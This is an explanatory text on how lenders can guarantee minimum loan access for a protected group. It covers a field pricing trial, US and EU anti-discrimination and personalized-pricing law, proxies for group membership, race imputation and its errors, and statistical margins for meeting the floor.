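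The trial swapped the goal and the constraint of an access-floor problem. Johnson and Lipscomb maximized the share of households using trucks while keeping the average loss per household below 1,750 CFA francs, about $3. Both problems amount to maximizing a weighted sum of revenue and access, so they lead to similar pricing rules. One difference is that these households could also hire a truck elsewhere, so a discount for someone who would have done so anyway didn't raise the share using trucks.

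In 2014, Johnson and Lipscomb surveyed 2,088 households and had them bid for a truck visit in an auction designed to make honest bids the best strategy. They combined the bids with records of past purchases to estimate demand, then built a rule that assigned each household a price of 10,000, 15,000, 17,500 or 20,000 francs, based on things like its utility bills and type of house. A truck visit cost the project about 17,500 francs, so the lowest price carried a large subsidy and the highest made a profit.

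In 2015, they offered these prices to 1,660 new households and compared those households over about 15 months with 1,284 in other neighborhoods that got no offer. The demand model had predicted that the trucks' share of all pit emptying would rise by about 10 percentage points overall and by 28.9 points among households assigned the lowest price. The actual gains were 4.4 points overall and between 7.9 and 9.6 points in the lowest-price group, depending on the statistical method. These estimates are significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence that the prices worked is moderate. Lipscomb (2023), in *Pricing People into the Market*, later estimated gains of 5.3 points overall and 12.7 points among households likely to choose the manual service. The 12.7-point gain is less than half the original prediction for the lowest-price group.

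Part of the shortfall came from putting the prices into practice. The simplified rule gave a household the same price as the full optimization only 79% of the time, and it tended to overcharge households that should have had the lowest price. A programming error also gave about 11% of households the wrong price, mostly too high, although the team later corrected the prices that were too high. More than half of the households that paid a deposit but never ordered a truck said they hadn't needed one yet. A simulation that assumed every customer received her intended price and decided immediately would not have shown any of these effects.

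The targeting went roughly as planned. In the control group, trucks did 99% of the emptying for households that would have been quoted the highest price, compared with 59% for those that would have been quoted the lowest. Almost all of the measured gain was among the lowest-price households.

Johnson and Lipscomb also simulated a price ceiling. Matching the average gain from targeted prices would have required an extra 2,478 francs of subsidy per household, more than the whole budget. The ceiling mainly helped richer households that had been paying high prices, while poorer ones still couldn't afford the service. This supports the earlier argument for a price cap when a group overpays and an access floor when it goes without the service.

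The trial offers better evidence than the simulations on whether people respond to such prices, because the households spent their own money. It offers less evidence on what a floor would cost a lender, because the project had a subsidy, faced no default risk, and never promised a particular level of access. If it had based such a promise on its demand model, it would have expected trucks to do about 88% of the emptying in the lowest-price group, 28.9 points above the control group's 59%, but the actual share was 68%.

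## What the law lets a lender do for a protected group

The simplest way to meet an access floor is to charge the protected group less, as when the lender in the running example charges low-income applicants 3 and everyone else 10. US credit law generally allows these prices. The same prices would generally be illegal if the two groups were women and men, even if the lender had set them to help women.

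### Why sex and income differ

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids US lenders from discriminating in "any aspect of a credit transaction", including the interest rate. At first it covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and an applicant's use of her rights under consumer credit law.

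Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of one of these traits. The act protects "any applicant", so a man who pays more because the lender gives women a discount can complain, just as a woman could if the discount went to men. Wanting to help women is not in itself a defense. Age is a partial exception, because lenders may favor elderly applicants when judging creditworthiness.

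Income isn't on the list, so a lender may offer a lower rate to anyone earning less than, say, $40,000. Banks also have a regulatory reason to do so, because under the Community Reinvestment Act regulators grade them partly on their lending to people with low and moderate incomes. But the lender should base the discount on income itself, not on whether someone receives public benefits, because that trait is on the list.

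A lender that wants to reach more women can still advertise to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under ECOA. The latest amendments, in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), expressly allow statements that encourage one group to apply. More women may then borrow, but the lender must offer them the same rates as similar men. Their access may not rise, because access is a share of applicants and the number of applicants has risen too.

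That share is also hard to measure. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's sex, except for purposes such as mortgage monitoring and testing their own compliance. Outside mortgages, a lender might not know which applicants a floor for women would cover.

### Neutral rules with unequal effects

A pricing rule that doesn't depend on sex can still leave women paying more than men. Until July 2026, Regulation B treated some such rules as illegal under a doctrine called disparate impact, or the "effects test". A neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group was illegal unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

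Courts generally accepted creditworthiness as a reason for unequal loan prices, but not willingness to pay. Many of the cases concerned markups. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), African American borrowers challenged a policy that let loan officers and brokers add charges unrelated to credit risk, and a federal court in Massachusetts allowed the case to proceed. Lenders settled many such claims, so higher courts had few chances to define the limit exactly.

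This doctrine made value-based pricing legally risky. In the running example, the cost already includes expected losses, so the whole gap between the prices of 4 and 10 comes from willingness to pay. If a group-blind rule had produced the same gap between men and women, the lender couldn't have defended it by pointing to risk. The doctrine also gave lenders a reason to look for prices with less unequal effects. If a lender had ignored an alternative such as an access floor that costs 1.5% of revenue, a plaintiff could have used that against it.

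The amended Regulation B drops the effects test. According to the CFPB, ECOA lacks the language about effects that led the Supreme Court to recognize disparate impact under other statutes, and the old test relied on congressional committee reports. Disparate-impact claims remain possible for mortgages, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. State laws may also be stricter.

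Dropping the test doesn't free a lender to favor women through neutral-looking rules. The official commentary forbids using a neutral criterion as a proxy "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected trait. A lender that cuts rates for low-income applicants because it wants more low-income borrowers seems safe, even if most of them are women, but it might not be if it chose its income cutoff because that cutoff would reach mostly women. Pricing software with an access floor for women raises the same problem, even if it has no data on an applicant's sex when it sets her rate. It is uncertain how courts will apply the new wording to such software.

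### Special purpose credit programs

ECOA contains an exception for lenders that want to favor a disadvantaged group. A lender may reserve credit for certain people under a special purpose credit program, which has to meet a social need and follow Regulation B. Before July 2026, a bank could have set up a loan program for women if it had evidence that they would probably be refused similar loans or offered worse terms. The CFPB has since changed the rules for programs that for-profit lenders offer or take part in:

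| | Before July 21, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Protected traits that can define who is eligible | Any | Not race, color, national origin or sex |
| Whom the program may serve | People who probably wouldn't get the credit, or would get it on less favorable terms | People who wouldn't get the credit |
| What the written plan must contain | The group to be helped and the lending standards | Also evidence of need, why the group wouldn't get the credit and, if the program uses a protected trait, why it can't do without it |
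| Evidence about each borrower | Not required | If the program uses a protected trait, evidence that she would have gone without the credit because of it |

Removing "less favorable terms" from the exception matters for access floors almost as much as the ban on using sex. The exception now covers people the lender would refuse, but not people it would approve who decline its rate. Suppose the low-income group in the running example is made up of people on public assistance. The lender approves all of them, but 60% decline a loan at its unconstrained price of 4. It can't use a special purpose program to cut their price to 3, because they all meet its standards of creditworthiness.

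The rule also requires evidence for each borrower. Consumer advocates told the CFPB that a lender would have to show it would otherwise have refused the borrower because of, for example, her marital status, and refusing her for that reason would itself be illegal. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concludes that the rule practically eliminates these programs for for-profit lenders. That seems right for programs that use protected traits. A bank can still design loans for people with little credit history, an example the CFPB gives, but it can't limit them to women.

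Supporters of the change argued that ECOA exists to secure equal access and that these programs deny good terms to people outside the favored group. Opponents replied that Congress wrote the exception into the statute because it knew that forbidding discrimination wouldn't be enough. One industry commenter proposed keeping programs based on sex or race but requiring evidence of need at the design stage, a review every three years and reports on who received the loans. The reports would have helped outsiders judge whether a program widened access, but the CFPB adopted its proposal unchanged.

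The new rules may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in May 2026, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rules, so lenders must follow them for now. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, and expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. A lender that drops a program now might be able to restart it later, though probably not soon.

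### The new laws on personalized prices

A separate group of laws targets personalized pricing itself, which their supporters call surveillance pricing, whether or not it affects a protected group. By July 2026, more than 50 bills on the subject were pending in 26 states, according to Skadden (2026), a law firm. Four measures show how differently they can treat loans and discounts:

| Measure | Status | Does it cover credit? | Does it allow a low-income discount? |
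|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act | Signed, takes effect August 1, 2027 | No | Probably, if the seller offers it openly |
| New York State's One Fair Price Act | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in mid-November | Largely exempt | Yes, if customers declare their own eligibility |
| New York City's Int. 891 | Passed on November 12, 2026, with the mayor in early December | Unclear | Probably, if it is transparent |
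| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) draft policy | Proposed on August 19, 2026 | Lenders other than banks | Yes, with disclosure where required |

New Jersey's act covers only groceries and certain household goods. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries* (2026) describes exceptions for specified differences in cost and for qualifying discounts that sellers offer openly. So a food shop could probably advertise a discount for low-income customers, but it couldn't quietly lower prices for people its software identified as poor.

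The New York State Assembly's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), goes much further. The state already requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but exempts financial institutions. The bill would ban such pricing and replace the exemption with a narrower one for prices "based in whole or in part on an evaluation of creditworthiness". Because of the words "in part", a lender that starts from a credit score and then adjusts its margin for willingness to pay may well be exempt. A lender that adjusted prices by browsing history alone would have a weaker case for exemption.

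Sellers outside the exemption could still offer discounts to broad groups such as veterans, seniors or teachers. The bill's list is open-ended, so people on low incomes could presumably qualify. Customers must say they belong to the group, and the seller can't infer it from other data. The seller must also give the discount to everyone who meets the published conditions. The state could fine a seller up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one.

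These conditions allow a group discount but rule out most personalization within the group. In the earlier example of a low-income group split between city and countryside, separate prices that raised average access to 50% brought rural access to 40%. A seller without the exemption would have to reach 50% by charging the whole group a single price of 3. At that price, 70% of the city customers would buy but only 30% of the rural ones, no more than at their unconstrained price. A separate discount for people who say they are rural might solve this, if that group counts as broad enough.

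Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by November 13, and its supporters feared she would weaken it, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). The city council had passed the city's own ban 44 to 5 the day before. That ban allows genuine discounts, which the council says include loyalty programs and student discounts, and sets fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Its official summary, on intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), mentions an exemption for "certain regulated activity" but does not specify whether that includes lending.

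The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has proposed disclosure instead of a ban. According to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*, the agency concedes in its draft that Congress hasn't given it power to prohibit personalized pricing in all circumstances. Where customers reasonably expect prices not to depend on personal data, a firm would have to tell them that a price is personalized, why, and what data it used. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) notes that the proposal covers personalized discounts and coupons.

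The law behind this policy gives the FTC authority over many online lenders and finance companies, but not over banks. Their customers presumably expect a credit score to affect the rate, so the duty to disclose is more likely to apply when the lender uses data unrelated to credit. A lender could make the disclosure and still charge the same prices.

### European rules

European Union law also forbids sellers from charging women and men different prices, even when statistics support the difference. A 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services let member states make an exception for insurance if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. The Belgian consumer organization Test-Achats challenged the exception, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, effective December 21, 2012.

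The ruling removed advantages for women as well as disadvantages. Young women had typically paid less than young men for car insurance because they had fewer serious accidents, and insurers could no longer offer new customers that discount. Insurers may still use data correlated with sex. In its guidelines on the ruling, the European Commission gives the example of engine size, which insurers can use because it affects risk in its own right, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars.

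The 2004 directive covers loans too, and it gives lenders slightly more room than the amended Regulation B. Member states may adopt measures to make up for disadvantages linked to sex. A firm may also provide a service mainly to one sex if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A lending program for women entrepreneurs might meet that test, but a lower rate offered to all women because they are more price-sensitive probably wouldn't.

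The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, requires lenders to tell consumers clearly when an offer is personalized through automated processing of their data, but this duty does not limit how far rates may differ. Member states had to apply the rules from November 20, 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It also forbids discrimination on grounds that include sex, but allows different conditions where objective criteria justify them, so an income-based discount seems possible.

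A notice like this helps borrowers who respond by looking for a better offer. Gillis notes that some borrowers expect little from shopping around, and the notice may change little for them. It also doesn't make a loan cheaper for someone who has no other offer.

### Would a ban widen access?

The access argument for a ban is that sellers can use data to find people with few alternatives. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. In a statement that New Jersey published when its act became law, Damon King of the New Jersey Institute for Social Justice said that low-income communities are less able to adjust to price increases. Supporters of a ban also often argue from privacy, which may be a good reason for a ban but is separate from access. EPIC (2026),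 a privacy organization, told the council that exploiting people's personal information to set prices is unfair.

A ban that brings back a uniform price helps low-income applicants if they tolerate high prices for this reason, but halves their access if they are the more price-sensitive group, as in the running example. The evidence on loans doesn't show that either case is generally true, so there is no good reason to expect a complete ban to widen access to credit.

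Business groups argue that even a ban with exceptions would end useful discounts. The Business Council of New York State (2026) says, for example, that the state bill would prohibit offering 10% off to a shopper who has left a coat in her online cart. The Partnership for New York City predicts in its *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that firms facing different city and state rules would drop all pricing based on customer data. These groups represent the firms that the laws would restrict, and the coat discount goes to any shopper who hesitates, whatever their income. But if firms withdraw discounts out of caution, the people who needed them still lose them.

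An exception for open discounts, like New York's, could preserve much of the benefit. A seller in the running example could set a list price of 10 and offer low-income customers 6 off, which gives the same prices as personalization. If low-income customers were the less price-sensitive group, the seller would earn more by giving the discount to richer customers, but it would have to say so publicly. Some sellers would do this through discounts for members of a profession, for example, but many would find it embarrassing, so the exception probably favors discounts for poorer customers.

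But the gain depends on people claiming the discount. If only half of the low-income customers in the running example claimed it, 40% of those claimants would buy at 4, and none of the others would buy at 10. Access for the whole group would be 20%, no better than under a uniform price. Some people won't hear about the discount, and others won't want to declare that they are poor. New York's bill lets a seller apply a discount automatically if it knows that a customer is eligible, but not if it has only guessed.

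For loans, a ban might change what people pay more than whether they borrow. In the South African experiment, take-up among women and poorer clients barely responded to rates at or below the usual level. If other borrowers are similar, neither personalization nor a ban would change their access much. Bans also don't set a minimum level of access. A complete ban would make a minimum harder to reach, because a lender that needed a price of 3 to bring low-income access to 50% would have to offer 3 to everybody.

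## Setting prices without using group membership

A lender that may not use a customer's sex to set her rate can still adopt an access floor for women. It uses sex only to check whether enough women borrow, and it sets rates from other data, such as address or employment. Any discount must then be based on traits that are more common among women, so men with those traits also get it, while women without them do not.

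Kallus and Zhou note that the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, ended up charging Asian customers more when it set prices by ZIP code. Strack and Yang warn that banning the use of group membership may have little effect because a firm can get similar results from other data. An access floor relies on the same correlations between other data and membership to help the group.

### A discount tied to a neighborhood

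Suppose the lender in the running example may not use income to set prices, just as it may not use sex, but it knows each applicant's neighborhood code. One neighborhood has 80% of the low-income applicants and 20% of the higher-income applicants. The rest live elsewhere, so the lender sets two prices.

The imaginary subsidy still works, but the lender now chooses a price for each set of traits instead of each person. Let q be the share of applicants with those traits who belong to the protected group, D₁(p) their take-up, and D₀(p) the take-up of everyone else with the same traits. For a subsidy of s on each loan to the group, the lender picks the price that maximizes

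p × [q × D₁(p) + (1 - q) × D₀(p)] + s × q × D₁(p).

It needs membership data to estimate q and the two demand curves, but the software that quotes the price sees only the traits.

Each group has 100 applicants, and 80 low-income and 20 higher-income applicants live in the neighborhood. The lender's revenue there at price p is p × (84 - 9p), which is highest at a price of 4.67. Elsewhere, higher-income applicants outnumber low-income applicants four to one. The lender earns the most there by charging 10, and no low-income applicant borrows at that price.

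| | Neighborhood price | Price elsewhere | Low-income access, neighborhood | Low-income access, elsewhere | Low-income access, whole group | Revenue per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 4.67 | 10 | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% | 2.98 |
| 50% floor, cheapest prices | 1.75 | 10 | 62.5% | 0% | 50% | 2.60 |
| 50% floor, other solution | 2 | 7 | 60% | 10% | 50% | 2.55 |

The floor costs the lender about 13% of its revenue, compared with 1.5% when it could use membership, mainly because blind prices give the group access of only 26.7%. The lender therefore has to raise access by 23 points instead of 10, and the loss grows with the square of the increase. The discount also goes to people it isn't meant for. Higher-income residents of the neighborhood account for just over half of the lost revenue, and 15 of the 18 who borrow at 1.75 would have borrowed at 4.67.

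The fifth of the group that lives elsewhere gets nothing, because the lender meets the floor by lending to more people in the neighborhood. It would keep doing so until the floor reached about 63%. At that point, it would become cheaper to cut the price elsewhere far enough for some low-income applicants there to borrow.

A solver can also stop at prices of 2 in the neighborhood and 7 elsewhere. Small changes to these prices lose revenue, because giving up the last low-income customers elsewhere raises revenue only once the price there passes 8. Stopping at 2 and 7 by mistake would cost the lender less than 0.05 per applicant and benefit most buyers. Higher-income applicants elsewhere would pay 7 instead of 10, and a tenth of the low-income applicants there would get loans. Low-income residents of the neighborhood would pay slightly more, 2 instead of 1.75. A regulator who wanted this outcome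 could get it by adding a 10% floor for low-income applicants outside the neighborhood.

### Better substitutes for membership

The cost depends heavily on how well the available traits predict group membership. If 95% of low-income applicants and 5% of the others lived in the neighborhood, the same floor would cost 3%.

| What the lender may use | Low-income access with no floor | Revenue with no floor | Revenue with a 50% floor | Loss |
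|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform price) | 20% | 2.70 | 2.03 | 25% |
| Neighborhood, 80% and 20% | 26.7% | 2.98 | 2.60 | 13% |
| Neighborhood, 95% and 5% | 36.5% | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3% |
| Membership | 40% | 3.30 | 3.25 | 1.5% |

A lender with a floor to meet therefore has a reason to collect data that reveal who belongs to the group, even if the data don't otherwise help predict demand. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, describe the same incentive for software that makes yes-or-no decisions. If other traits reveal membership completely, a rule that ignores membership can reproduce any rule that uses it, and they argue that the first rule should be no less legally suspect than the second. Where to draw the line when traits reveal membership only partly is unsettled. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After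 Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test for proxies, which are variables that stand in for a protected trait, and suggests capping how much an algorithm may rely on them.

When traits only partly predict group membership, a blind rule can hurt some of the people it is meant to help. Lipton and colleagues simulated a hiring process in which women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and past employers had looked only at experience. They trained software to hire men and women at similar rates without using sex in its decisions. The software gave weight to hair length, so it accepted some long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women whom a rule based on experience alone would have hired.

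An access floor can't hurt members this way compared with blind prices that have no floor, because the subsidy only gives the lender a reason to lower prices. Access parity can hurt them, because it also acts like a tax on loans to outsiders. In the running example, blind access parity would lower the neighborhood price to 2.31 and raise the price elsewhere from 10 to 13.04. Members of the protected group living elsewhere would face the higher price too. This is another reason to prefer floors when the lender can't see who belongs to the group.

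### Equal average prices, with and without membership

Kallus and Zhou worked out the most profitable way for a lender to give two groups the same average price, both when it may use group membership and when it may not. They assumed that demand falls linearly as the price rises. Their result is easiest to follow when the groups are the same size, everyone is equally price-sensitive, and people with the same traits have the same demand regardless of group. Prices then differ between groups only because the groups have different traits.

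Call the gap in average unconstrained prices g. If the lender may use membership, it lowers every price in the higher-priced group by g/2 and raises every price in the other group by g/2. If it may not, it has to move prices according to traits. Let w be the share of people with given traits who belong to the higher-priced group, minus the share who belong to the other group, and let R be the average of w² over all applicants. The blind price is

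unconstrained price - (g/2) × w/R.

R is 1 if traits reveal membership completely and close to 0 if they reveal almost nothing. When R is small, the lender has to change many people's prices a lot to shift the group averages a little.

In a new pair of groups, 80% of the lower-priced group and 20% of the other again live in one neighborhood. Take-up is 0.6 - 0.05p for everyone in the neighborhood and 1 - 0.05p for everyone elsewhere. The unconstrained prices are 6 in the neighborhood and 10 elsewhere, so the groups pay 6.80 and 9.20 on average, and g is 2.40.

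| | No requirement | Parity using membership | Parity without membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-priced group, neighborhood | 6 | 7.20 | 8 |
| Higher-priced group, neighborhood | 6 | 4.80 | 8 |
| Lower-priced group, elsewhere | 10 | 11.20 | 8 |
| Higher-priced group, elsewhere | 10 | 8.80 | 8 |
| **Revenue per applicant** | 3.40 | 3.33 | 3.20 |

Without using group membership, the lender can equalize the two groups' average prices only by charging everybody 8. This costs it nearly three times as much as equalizing them using membership. Everyone in the neighborhood, from either group, would rather the lender used membership, because they would pay 7.20 or 4.80 instead of 8, but everyone elsewhere would rather it didn't.

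Both groups prefer prices that use membership where w is below -R, which happens at traits typical of the lower-priced group. Kallus and Zhou place this case at traits typical of the higher-priced group, and they conclude that the lower-priced group always prefers the use of membership. This looks like a sign error, because their proof takes the constraint's shadow price to be negative, while the formula in their theorem makes it positive. They are still right that ignoring membership can leave some people in both groups worse off.

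Both versions of parity reduce access in the lower-priced group. Its take-up falls from 34% to 28% under each, because its average price rises to 8. Using group membership to set prices only changes which members of the group lose out.

### When a blind model misjudges risk

So far we have assumed that the lender knows what each loan costs it, but ignoring group membership can also distort its estimate of that cost. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform arranged in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision without using race or sex. They reasoned that if a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn roughly the same return.

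Loans to women returned 9.1% a year, and loans to men returned 8.3%. Women paid almost the same average rate as men (19.6% against 19.7%), even though they defaulted less often (10.5% against 11.8%). The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, which should have made loans to men more profitable, since men were the riskier group. Shopping around didn't seem to explain the gap either. Coots and colleagues estimated that loans to women would still have earned more if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested.

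The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the same data without using race or sex. This model slightly overestimated women's risk of default. Adding race and sex corrected the error but barely changed overall accuracy, so a lender that checked only overall accuracy might miss the error. The researchers estimated that the corrected model would raise approvals by about 1.5 percentage points for women and lower them by 0.5 points for men, whose average interest rate would rise by 0.3 points. However, the law forbids lenders to use a model that includes race and sex.

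Overestimating a group's risk works like a tax on lending to that group, while an access floor works like a subsidy. If the lender in the original example set separate prices for each group and overestimated the cost of each low-income loan by 1, it would charge low-income borrowers 4.50 instead of 4, and their access would fall from 40% to 35%. An accurate risk model might therefore provide some of the access that a floor would.

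Correcting the model would have the opposite effect on Black borrowers, cutting their approvals by about 3 points and raising their average rate by 0.8 points. The blind model underestimated their risk, and loans to them returned only 7.7%. A lender that wants to protect both groups' access would still need a floor for at least one group, because a more accurate model can reduce access.

The study covers only one platform and can't show whether it wrongly refused people. Still, it is good evidence that removing sex from a model doesn't remove the effect of sex on prices. One compromise is to let lenders collect data on sex but not use it in decisions. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, by Kelley, Ovchinnikov and Hardoon, simulates online lending under that rule, a rule that allows both collection and use, and one that allows neither. Ovchinnikov (2022) summarizes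 the research in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* and says that collecting protected information may reduce discrimination and increase profit.

### Guessing who belongs to the group

A US lender with no record of its applicants' race or sex has to guess who belongs to a protected group before it can check whether the group's access meets a floor. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), official guidelines tell bank examiners to consider guessing group membership too when they compare approval rates.

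The standard method for estimating race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address. For each racial group, BISG multiplies the share of people with that surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's members who live in that area, then divides by the sum of these products over all groups (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, *Imputing Race*, 2026).

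Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black, and an area is home to 2 in every 1,000 Black people and 0.5 in every 1,000 others. The chance that a resident with that surname is Black is

(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 63%.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. Sex is easier to guess because a first name often indicates it, but the platform that Coots and colleagues studied couldn't assign a sex to 17% of its borrowers.

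A lender can turn such probabilities into an access figure in two ways. It can assign each applicant to a group when the probability passes a threshold, or it can count a 63% chance as 0.63 of a member. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the error in each. For the weighted count, the error in a group's measured access is the average, over all applicants, of

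q × (1 - q) × (outsiders' take-up - members' take-up),

divided by the group's share of applicants. As before, q is the share of people with the same traits who belong to the group. The count is right if members and outsiders with the same traits borrow equally often. If members borrow less, it credits the group with some of the outsiders' loans.

The lender in the running example would make this mistake if it guessed income from the neighborhood code. The threshold method treats everyone in the neighborhood as low-income. The weighted method counts each applicant from the neighborhood as 0.8 of a low-income applicant and each applicant from elsewhere as 0.2.

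| Neighborhood price (10 elsewhere) | True low-income access | Threshold method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.67 | 26.7% | 42.0% | 41.6% |
| 3.50 | 36.0% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 1.75 | 50.0% | 68.3% | 62.6% |

At prices of 3.50 and 10, the weighted method estimates low-income access at 50%. The lender could report that it had met the floor and lost only 2% of its revenue, even though just 36% of low-income applicants had borrowed.

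Guessing group membership is riskier when measuring access than when measuring approvals. An algorithm that ignores membership makes the same approval decision for members and outsiders with identical traits, so a weighted count based on all those traits is unbiased. Chen and colleagues make this point about automated decisions generally. But access also depends on whether the applicant accepts the rate, and a poorer applicant may refuse one that her richer neighbor accepts.

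The direction of the error also varies. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 whose applicants had stated their race. The threshold method understated approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants, which exaggerated the racial gaps, while the weighted method understated the gaps. In the running example, the threshold method overstates low-income access, partly because the lender gives its discount in the neighborhood where the group is concentrated.

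### Meeting the floor on paper

A lender that has to meet a target based on estimated race will favor the applicants who help it meet the target at the lowest cost. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) models a lender that has to approve Black and other applicants at equal rates, as measured by BISG, which estimates race from names and addresses. Without the rule, the lender approves 9.0% of other applicants and 4.6% of Black applicants. With it, the measured gap is zero, but the true rates are 8.2% and 7.2%, so about a quarter of the original gap remains. The measured gap disappears because the lender approves more people of any race whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black. Black applicants with other names and addresses gain less.

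Greenwald and colleagues then compared BISG with a classification based on applicants' photographs, using small-business loan applications from 2017 to 2019. The gap in approval rates was 1.3 percentage points when measured with BISG and 2.3 points when measured with photographs. The smaller gap under BISG fits their model but doesn't prove that lenders were gaming the measure, since BISG can understate a gap even when lenders ignore the measure.

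Newer methods don't reliably solve the problem. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez tested several on 267,212 government-backed business loans whose recipients had reported their race. Every method that classified individuals counted too many White owners and too few Black ones. Three of the methods tested, including BISG, reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian owners in how often they had borrowed from online lenders.

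One method, from *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), corrects the estimated gaps instead of classifying individuals. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome after accounting for race, location and other recorded traits. Its estimates were close to the true gaps among White, Black and Hispanic owners but less accurate for gaps involving Asian owners. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez suggest that Asian surnames also indicate a family's country of origin, which can affect borrowing independently of race.

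A lender could avoid much of this by using the exception for compliance testing to ask a random sample of applicants which group they belong to, though applicants may decline to answer. In the running example, the lender would need to ask only enough people to learn how often low-income applicants borrow in the neighborhood and how often they do elsewhere. At prices of 3.50 and 10, those rates would be 45% and zero, which give the true figure of 36% when weighted by where the group lives. However, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite research showing that people's willingness to state their race is related to their economic circumstances, so a sample with many refusals could mislead the lender too.

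## Keeping the guarantee after launch

A lender that knows exactly who belongs to a protected group still has to predict how many of its members will accept their rates. If an unbiased model predicts 50% access, actual access is about as likely to fall below 50% as to exceed it. A lender that has promised 50% access therefore has to aim above 50%, test its prices before relying on them, and keep checking actual access for as long as the promise lasts.

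### Why a floor can fail

One reason is chance. If only 46% of low-income applicants would really borrow at the chosen price, a test on 400 of them will show 50% or more about 6% of the time. A bigger test makes this less likely, but it doesn't help a lender that fits the wrong kind of demand curve and uses that curve to predict access at prices it never tried. In vaccine simulations by Elmachtoub and colleagues, the seller missed its access targets when it used the wrong kind of curve.

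Optimization makes ordinary estimation errors worse. Suppose the lender in the running example charges low-income applicants 4 and knows that 40% of them borrow. Cutting the price by 1 would raise access by 10 percentage points throughout the group, but the lender estimates 13 points for one half and 7 for the other, errors that cancel out on average. According to these estimates, the cheapest way to reach 50% access is to charge 2.54 in the half that looks more responsive and 3.86 in the other. The lender expects access of 59% and 41%, but gets 54.6% and 41.4%. The average is 48% instead of 50% because the lender gave the larger discount to the half whose response it had overestimated. With hundreds of segments, some of the errors will be much larger.

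Even accurate estimates go out of date. In the earlier example of a group split between city and countryside, the cheapest prices that met a 50% floor gave 60% access in the city and 40% in the countryside. If the rural share of applicants grows from half to 70%, the group's access drops to 46%, even though each person is as likely to borrow as before. A rival's new offer can also change how people respond to the same rate.

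*Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* (2026), which studies services with limited capacity, warns of temporary fairness violations when demand surges. A lender that checks only its annual average could miss a month of such violations. The paper also finds that a seller who must stay fair throughout shouldn't always raise its price as demand grows.

### How far above the floor to aim

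Suppose the lender wants to be 95% confident that access is at least 50%. It tries a price on n members of the group and finds that a share A of them borrow. The usual approximation requires

A - 1.645 × √(A(1 - A)/n) ≥ 50%.

The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve, where a random result exceeds its mean by more than that many standard errors only 5% of the time. With 400 members, A has to be about 54.1%. In the running example, the lender reaches this by charging 2.59 instead of 3.

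| Basis for the promise | Access to aim for | Low-income price | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand known exactly | 50% | 3 | 1.5% |
| Test of 2,500 members | 51.6% | 2.84 | 2.1% |
| Test of 400 members | 54.1% | 2.59 | 3.0% |
| Separate floors for five subgroups, 80 members tested in each | 62.6% | 1.74 | 7.7% |

The smaller test doubles the cost of the floor. In the final row, the subgroups are assumed to have identical demand, and the lender wants to be 95% confident that all five floors hold at once. Protecting small subgroups is expensive here even though none is harder to reach than the others.

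These figures are based on the simplifying assumptions that the lender tests only the price it will later charge, that future applicants come from the same population as those tested, and that applicants decide independently of one another. They also rely on a bell-curve approximation. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a more cautious method that doesn't need this approximation, the lender would need 56.1% in the test of 400.

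The promise also concerns the underlying chance of borrowing, not the number of loans in a particular month. If the lender promised that at least half of its next 400 low-income applicants would borrow, it would have to allow for random variation among those applicants as well as in the test, and aim for about 55.8%.

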